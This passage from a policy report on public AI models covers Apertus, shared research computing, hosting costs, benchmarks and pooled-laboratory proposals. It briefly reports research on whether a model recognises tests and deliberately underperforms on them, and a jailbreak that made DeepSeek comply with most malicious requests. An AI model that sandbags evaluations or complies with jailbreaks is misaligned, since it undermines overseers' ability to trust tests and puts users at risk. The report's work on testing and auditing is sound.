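The institutes still have considerable influence for the money involved, because fixing a widely used product protects far more people than making a safer public model that few use. They would have more influence over development itself if governments made the institutes' tests a condition of release or of public contracts.

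Testing may also become less reliable as models improve. Google's report has a section on whether its model recognises tests and deliberately performs worse on them. A tester who sees only the answers is unlikely to notice this, and would need access to the model's reasoning or internal activity to find out.

### The National Deep Inference Fabric

Researchers who want to study a model's internal activity need its weights and enough chips to run it. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Storing them in memory would require at least 11 H100s, while a typical academic project has four chips.

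The National Deep Inference Fabric lets researchers share the cost of running large open-weight models, which it hosts on a public machine at the University of Illinois. Northeastern University leads the project, which began in 2024 with $9 million from the US National Science Foundation. A researcher writes a short program specifying what to record or change at a chosen point inside the network. The service runs the model as instructed and returns the result. Many researchers can use the same copy of a model without downloading it.

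A researcher could, for example, look for activity inside a model that accompanies false statements, suppress it and see whether the answers become more accurate. Companies that sell access to closed models rarely allow this kind of experiment. Researchers who use the service don't need a developer's permission for each study, but it can host only models whose weights are available.

#### Do findings on open models carry over?

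The value of this research for private frontier models depends on whether they behave like the smaller open ones. Experience with Apertus suggests that this shouldn't be assumed. A method for detecting false statements from a model's internal activity worked on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 but at first failed on the Apertus model of the same size. Signals inside Apertus grew about a hundredfold towards its later layers, and the method worked only after researchers corrected for this.

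The same training can affect models of different sizes differently, even within one family. The charter stage helped the smaller Apertus model far more than the larger one. One form of preference training worked well on the smaller model but made the larger one's answers short and brittle until the team added another stage before it.

The kind of failure found in a small, open model probably carries over to large, private ones better than its exact size or its remedy. If a small model learns to hide shortcuts under a certain penalty, developers of large models have good reason to check for the same problem. But a public laboratory that finds a remedy on an open model cannot tell whether it works on a closed one unless the company tries it or gives the laboratory access. The institutes can therefore complement the open research service by checking private models for problems that the service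 discovers in open ones.

### Access that companies can withdraw

Tan and colleagues note that companies sometimes give outside researchers credits worth $1,000 or more to test closed models. The companies can still monitor and revoke this access, so a researcher who depends on it may hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses them. Government institutes are in a stronger position because a company that excluded them would attract attention, but a voluntary agreement gives them no way to insist on more time or a closer look.

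In 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI assurance levels to clarify how much an audit can establish. The lowest is an audit of a particular system over a limited time. The highest is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Higher levels require more access to information that companies keep private.

Such a scale would help governments and customers understand what a company means when it says outsiders have tested its model. Testers who question a model for a week through an ordinary connection might find a jailbreak, but they could not tell whether the company's internal monitoring works. But the levels do not give testers a right of access, so a company could accept the lowest level and refuse the rest unless a law, a large customer or an insurer required more.

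The European Union's AI Act provides some of that right by allowing the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. Using this power well requires people who know what to ask for, and a public body can train them in part by building and testing a model like Apertus.

Once testers have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can withdraw their access to it. In September 2025 the American institute published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it could download and run itself. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The institute did not need DeepSeek's permission to run the tests or publish the results, but DeepSeek had not agreed to fix the problems it found.

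## Running a public model and judging whether it was worth building

An ordinary user of the largest Apertus model needs about CHF 0.40 of computing a month at a commercial host's prices. A public service that reserves many chips for few users can spend hundreds of times that amount per user. Apertus 1.5 translates into Romansh far better than the company models in the same test, but is much worse than them at mathematics and science. Whether such a model is worth building depends on what its funders want, and on whether adapting a company's model would give them the same thing for less money.

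### Hosting after the release

A released model is a set of files that somebody has to load onto chips before anyone can use it. They then have to keep the software patched, spread requests across machines and help users when something breaks. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says that the builders of public models publish weights and research but do not run production services.

For the first Apertus release, the telecoms company Swisscom offered access in Switzerland, and the nonprofit Public AI Inference Utility offered it everywhere else. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) announced that the Utility had set aside more than 115,000 GPU-hours on 20 clusters for September 2025. That is about 160 chips running all month, and would cost $345,000 at the cloud price of $3 per GPU-hour. Setting aside that much every month for a year would take almost a quarter of the GPU-hours used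 to pretrain the largest model.

Amazon, AI Singapore and CSCS, the Swiss supercomputing centre, were among the donors that supplied the chips. According to Public AI's *About the Inference Utility*, free access depends on donated GPU time and advertising subsidies. Public AI hopes that states and institutions will pay in the long term, and plans paid tiers for users who need higher availability. It had little experience of hosting, and its *Behind the scenes* (2026) describes how Amazon's engineers helped it work out how many clusters Apertus would need.

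CSCS opened its own service in July 2026, together with Apertus 1.5. It deducts researchers' use from the computing time their projects already have. CSCS promises not to record prompts or answers (*LLM Inference API Service*). This protects confidential work but prevents the Swiss team from learning from these conversations as a company would. The service runs at a single site, and CSCS tells users to expect interruptions.

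The centre offers open-weight models from companies alongside Apertus. It recommends Apertus for general use, but its setup examples for programming tools use a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

The selection of hosted models also changes quickly. CSCS removed the first Apertus models in October 2026, three months after their successors arrived, and removed three company models in November. A researcher who needs the same version for years therefore has to keep a copy and run it elsewhere.

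The Apertus team continues to support its models between releases. Users of the first models reported that answers broke down in long conversations, particularly when the language changed. Xu and colleagues explain that none of the team's tests had measured this, so the team added an automatic check for repetition. Each new candidate must now also pass about 65 compatibility checks before distribution.

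NHR@FAU, the computing centre at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, started a much smaller language model service in late October 2025 and had issued more than 200 access keys after six months (NHR@FAU, 2026). It received no funding for the work and therefore accepted no formal obligations. This arrangement is enough for experiments, but a hospital or a tax office would need a guarantee that the service will still be running next year.

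### The cost per user

For a service with its own reserved chips, the basic calculation is:

cost per user = chips × hours × price per GPU-hour ÷ active users

The project notes *meeting 2025-11-10* (2025) put the Utility's active users at 1,534 and call the number "not very reliable". If the September allocation had served that many people, each would have cost:

115,000 × $3 ÷ 1,534 = $225 a month

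This is probably far too high for normal operation. The Utility reserved the chips for a launch and may not have used them all, and the user count dates from two months later.

Token prices give a much lower figure. Suppose someone asks 200 questions a month, each with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. Safe Swiss Cloud's *Private AI pricing* lists the 70-billion-parameter Apertus at CHF 0.712 per million input tokens and CHF 2.553 per million output tokens, so the monthly cost is:

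0.2 × 0.712 + 0.1 × 2.553 = CHF 0.40

The German host Gosign charges €1.4375 per million tokens in its catalogue entry *Apertus*, which comes to €0.43 for the same use.

A third estimate uses the Swiss centre's rates. A node with four chips cost CHF 2.69 an hour in July 2026, down from the CHF 2.85 that CSCS charged academic users in January 2025. An example response in the centre's documentation suggests the large Apertus model runs on four chips. At the July 2026 rate, running one node all month costs about CHF 1,960.

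| Basis | Users | Cost per user per month |
|---|---|---|
| The Utility's September allocation | 1,534 | $225 |
| One CSCS node | 100 | CHF 20 |
| One CSCS node | 1,534 | CHF 1.30 |
| Tokens from a commercial host | Any number | CHF 0.40 |

Most of the differences come from idle chips. If 1,534 people each asked the assumed 200 questions, they would need only about 60 output tokens per second on average, which one node could probably supply outside busy hours. A commercial host can fill quiet periods with other customers' requests, while a small public service usually cannot.

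The Swiss rate is probably subsidised as well. It works out at CHF 0.67 per chip-hour, well below the $1.60 per chip-hour for Isambard-AI's purchase price alone.

These estimates don't show salaries separately, and salaries can easily exceed the cost of the chips. One engineer paid $129,000 a year, like an American assistant professor, would add $7 a month per user across 1,534 users. So a small public body will usually save money by paying a host per token, unless its documents must stay in the building. Safe Swiss Cloud's minimum monthly charge of CHF 95 would cover about 240 such users.

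### Apertus against models of similar size

Xu and colleagues ran the same tests on Apertus 1.5 and other models that anyone can download. In the table, Ai2's Olmo models are fully open, while Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma are open-weight. All the models answered without written reasoning, and the scores are percentages.

| Test | Apertus 1.5, 8 billion | Olmo 3, 7 billion | Qwen3.5, 9 billion | Apertus 1.5, 70 billion | Olmo 3.1, 32 billion | Gemma 4, 31 billion |
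|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 87.1 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.9 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 48.8 | 52.7 | 76.0 | 56.4 | 66.0 | 84.8 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 27.2 | 31.5 | 57.6 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 72.1 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 51.2 | 77.2 | 87.2 | 64.0 | 79.6 | 96.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 68.8 | 81.6 | 88.3 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 92.0 |
| Knowledge in many languages | 59.4 | 46.4 | 74.6 | 66.5 | 65.0 | 84.7 |
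| Knowledge of Switzerland | 64.6 | 53.4 | 67.9 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 77.8 |

The smaller Apertus follows instructions better than any other model of its size in the comparison, but it does little better than guessing on GPQA, an advanced science test with four possible answers per question. Both company models score higher than the Apertus model they are compared with, even on questions about Switzerland.

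Written reasoning helps the Apertus models, but not enough to match the Olmo models. With it switched on, the two Apertus models solved 22 to 24 percent of the problems in a 2025 American school mathematics contest, while Olmo 3 solved 69 percent and Olmo 3.1 solved 79 percent. The Olmo models are also fully open, so openness cannot be the main reason for the gap. Ai2's training for mathematics was much more effective, and the Swiss team can study how Ai2 did it.

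Apertus does relatively better outside English. Xu and colleagues write that the smaller model trails Qwen3.5 by 13 points on English knowledge but by only two or three on multilingual and cultural tests. The 12 scores they list for those tests actually show an average gap of about six points, but that is still much smaller than the gap in English.

#### Translation into Romansh

For translation, the team used a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many short sequences of letters a translation shares with a human one. Averaged over six written forms of Romansh, translations from German scored as follows:

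| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5, 8 billion | 59.8 |
| Apertus 1.0, 8 billion | 48.1 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 42.5 |

Judges who did not know which model had produced each translation agreed that Apertus had improved. For Sursilvan, one of the six forms, they gave Apertus 1.5 an average of 77 out of 100, compared with 52 for its predecessor, 3.5 for EuroLLM and 0 for Ministral, a small model from the French company Mistral. The judges were team members and their professional contacts, and they did not rate Gemma's translations.

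About two thirds of the lead over Gemma appeared only with version 1.5, and Xu and colleagues attribute that gain to targeted post-training. A funder who wanted only Romansh translation could therefore try training Gemma on the same examples first, at a small fraction of the cost of building a model.

The new version also translated worse into some languages. Its score for English into Filipino fell from 60.2 to 47.5, and for English into Serbian in Cyrillic script from 54.9 to 8.2, possibly because it answered in the Latin alphabet. The judges gave its translations into two Swiss German dialects only 34 and 28 out of 100.

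#### Distance from the frontier

Nearly all the models in these comparisons are downloadable, so the gap to closed frontier models has to be estimated indirectly. Meta's Llama 3.3, released in December 2024, beats the larger Apertus 1.5 model on 17 of the 19 general tests that Xu and colleagues report. Both have 70 billion parameters, so when Apertus 1.5 came out in July 2026, it was more than a year and a half behind a company's model of the same size. Today's frontier models are much further ahead. Gemma 4, which can run on one H100, beats Apertus on every test in the table above, and Mozilla found that even the best model that runs on a single chip scored 23 points below the overall leader on a general index of capability.

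The team did test closed systems on one set of very hard translations. The smaller Apertus model got 12 of 911 texts right (1.32 percent), more than Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 or Google Translate, but 12 correct translations are far too few to establish that it translates better.

#### Prelude 9B

Prelude is a base model, so a fair comparison is with the base versions of Apertus, Olmo and Qwen. OpenEuroLLM published intermediate versions of Prelude for studying how abilities develop during training, and listed its evaluation as still under way. OpenEuroLLM automatically checks each version by having it complete four simple sentences, such as one about the capital of France, in 36 languages. This can detect a broken model but does not measure how well a working one performs.

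Training Prelude took about three fifths as many operations as training the smaller Apertus 1.5 model, so it will probably score close to other fully open base models of its size and well below Qwen3.5. The smaller Apertus base model averages 53 percent on reasoning, mathematics and programming, compared with 55 for Olmo 3 and 72 for Qwen3.5. On multilingual tests it averages 49.5, slightly ahead of Qwen3.5's 48.3, so Prelude also has its best chance of keeping up with Qwen3.5 on those tests.

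### Who uses public models

The Canton of Ticino is the best-documented user of Apertus. Its administration handles confidential documents in several languages, and employees who use online translators such as DeepL have to remove sensitive details by hand. A local company, Artificialy, adapted the smaller Apertus 1.0 model to translation, and the canton installed it in its own data centre. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes a first test with around 100 employees.

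In the company's own tests, the small model scored 90 percent before adaptation and 94 percent after. The larger Apertus scored 92 percent and Meta's Llama Scout 91.4 percent, both apparently without adaptation. Llama might have gained as much from the same training, so the results do not show that Apertus was the better starting point.

Confidentiality did not require a public model either, since Mixtral, the open-weight Mistral model used in Artificialy's earlier translation tool, can also run on a customer's premises. The canton's head of systems said the public model's documented training data was an important reason for switching, because a public administration should use ethical software.

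CSCS (2026) reported two more uses. Researchers at EPFL chose Apertus as one of the base models for MeditronFO, a fully open framework for building medical language models. The Basel news site Bajour runs Apertus locally to prepare political items for its daily newsletter. Its journalists also built a tool that searches years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who contradict their earlier positions, and they are offering it to other newsrooms.

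These examples show that organisations can use Apertus for real work. But they come from the model's makers, and nobody has published the number of documents translated, the hours saved or the errors made.

#### Download counts

Tan and colleagues collected monthly downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in late January 2026.

| Model | Maker | Monthly downloads |
|---|---|---|
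| CLAP, which matches sounds with text | LAION | 14 million |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Meta | 6 million |
| OpenCLIP, which matches images with text | LAION | 1 to 2 million per version |
| Pythia | EleutherAI | 900,000 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | Ai2 | 170,000 |

LAION trained its models on public supercomputers. Tan and colleagues conclude that open projects can match companies when they have such support. There is good evidence for this in models like LAION's, which are far smaller than general-purpose language models and often serve as components in other software. Among language models, however, Meta's Llama had 35 times as many downloads as Olmo.

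Downloads are a poor measure of use. An automated test may download the same model every time it runs, while a hospital can download a model once and use it for years. A company that hosts a model for a million people may also need only one copy. Older models have had more time to be built into other programs, so download counts favour Llama 3.1 and Pythia over Olmo 3. The counts also don't show whether the model did the job or whether another would have done it just as well.

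A public project could learn more from a short yearly survey. The Swiss team already sends updates to people who registered to download Apertus. It could ask them what they built, how many people use it and what they would have used instead of Apertus.

### What a funder should measure

Projects like Apertus have several aims, so people judging them afterwards can easily point to whichever went best. A funder can avoid this by choosing the aims and how to measure them before training starts.

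| Aim | Measure | Evidence from Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier capability | Months behind the best model, on tests the team did not design | More than 18 months behind a company model of equal size |
| Independence | Services that would keep running if a foreign supplier withdrew | Users can host it themselves, but Alps depends on Nvidia chips |
| Research access | Outside studies that needed the training data or intermediate versions | A public website collects studies of the models |
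| Language coverage | Human ratings in each language, compared with the best alternative | Strong in Romansh, poor in Swiss German dialects |
| Training people | People who have run a large training job, and their employers three years later | 14 of 16 infrastructure staff returned for version 1.5, but only 3 of 12 in pretraining |

Imanol Schlag, one of the Swiss team's leaders, said in the CSCS announcement that Apertus was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Its low scores in science are a weakness, but they do not mean that the project failed by its own goals.

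The funder should also price any cheaper way to meet each aim. AI Singapore greatly improved an Nvidia model's Tamil and Burmese with about $26,000 of computing, while pretraining the largest Apertus took about $18 million worth. Research on how training data shapes a model has no such alternative. Adapting a company's model partly meets the aim of training people, because it teaches useful skills but not how to keep a three-month run going on 4,096 chips. Events are an even cheaper way to teach people to use models. Hack Apertus' *Build on Apertus* announces one online and six local hackathons in Switzerland between October 2026 and May 2027.

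*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a report for the United Nations University, recommends that funders link renewal to regular reports on outcomes, not just to a label that a project receives at the start. It also notes that no AI system has yet received formal recognition as a "digital public good", a certification for open technology that serves development goals.

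### The case against building

#### The market already supplies cheap models

Companies offer strong models at very low prices. Maxim AI's price calculator *Apertus-8B-Instruct-2509* lists both the smaller Apertus 1.0 model and OpenAI's gpt-6-luna at $0.10 per million input tokens. A customer who only wants good answers has little reason to choose the public model.

Tan and colleagues reply that cheap access gives the public no control, because a company can withdraw a product or change its terms. They cite reports that Llama 4 would be the last open release in Meta's Llama family, and Alibaba's decision in April 2026 to end free access to its programming tool Qwen Code.

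The risk is real, but it justifies keeping copies of good open-weight models and learning to host them, as CSCS does, rather than training from scratch. Building a model does add some protection. If all the major suppliers stopped releasing weights, a country with an experienced team could continue from its own latest model, although that model would start well behind the leading ones.

Tan and colleagues also mention GPT-SW3, which Swedish researchers built because ChatGPT was poor at Swedish and other Scandinavian languages. Companies' models have since improved. In the Swiss team's tests of translation from English into Swedish, Gemma 4 scored 63.9 and Apertus 1.5 scored 61.4. Companies can evidently close such a gap for a language with millions of speakers, but they have not done so for Romansh.

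#### Public projects are slow

Critics expect public AI to face the same delays and political interference as other government technology projects. Tan and colleagues accept the concern but point to successes such as GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope. These examples can't settle whether public AI would avoid those problems, because they leave out the projects that failed.

Recent AI projects provide better evidence, but it is mixed. The Swiss team released Apertus 1.5 less than 11 months after the first version, and Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) promises Apertus 2 in "months, not years". That is a respectable pace for a team with many students and a shared machine. OpenEuroLLM, which has 20 partners, had released mainly reference models with 2 billion parameters by the end of its first year. Within four months of opening its service, CSCS had replaced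 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with a newer version.

Slowness matters most for general assistants, because users compare them with the latest commercial product. It does less harm to a translation tool for a language with few speakers or to a documented model for research, because these can remain useful for years.

#### Regulation or procurement would do more

Tan and colleagues want governments to build public models in addition to regulating companies, partly to demonstrate good practice. They argue that regulation can curb harmful behaviour but does little to ensure that people get the systems they need.

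The critics have the stronger case on safety, because fixing a product like ChatGPT protects far more people than use Apertus. The case for a public model is more convincing on languages and research. A law can require a company to disclose more about its data, but it would be a poor way to improve a model's Romansh grammar.

Procurement works better when it supports public models than when it competes with them. Tan and colleagues argue that governments should use the money they already spend on AI products to serve the public interest. Ticino did roughly this when it chose a local supplier whose tool uses a model with documented data. If more governments asked for such documentation in their tenders, companies would have a reason to provide it, and public models would gain customers. Without such buyers, even a well-built public model may remain a research project.

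### A "CERN for AI" and an "Airbus for AI"

Two proposals would pool the resources of many countries. A "CERN for AI" would be modelled on the European particle physics laboratory, which its member states fund together. The model for an "Airbus for AI" is the aircraft maker that grew out of several countries' firms. Public AI describes the Airbus proposal as a frontier laboratory made up of existing national laboratories and leading national companies. Tan and colleagues envisage many national organisations, each run as a public utility.

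Tan and colleagues give no budget for either proposal, but other projects' costs suggest a range. A large AI gigafactory of the kind the European Union plans would cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. Using all 100,000 of its advanced chips, a joint laboratory could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, the upper limit for most Claude models of 2026, in about 12 days. It would have only about 15 percent of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. To match Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, the members would have to spend almost $40 billion a year.

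An Airbus-style network could start more cheaply, because its members already have staff and machines. But a large training run is hard to divide between distant sites, so the network would eventually need one very large machine as well. OpenEuroLLM won more than 10 million GPU-hours on four supercomputers, about a seventh of what a run of 10²⁶ operations needs on H100s.

The comparison with CERN is imperfect because CERN has no commercial competitors and a collider can produce new results for decades. A public AI laboratory would compete with companies for staff from its first day, and its chips would need replacing within a few years, so its members would have to commit to repeated purchases rather than a single construction project. They would also have to agree on the laboratory's purpose, because that determines its budget. Trying to match the best commercial models would require closer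 to $40 billion a year, while a laboratory that studies training methods or builds models for neglected languages could do valuable work with far less than €5 billion.
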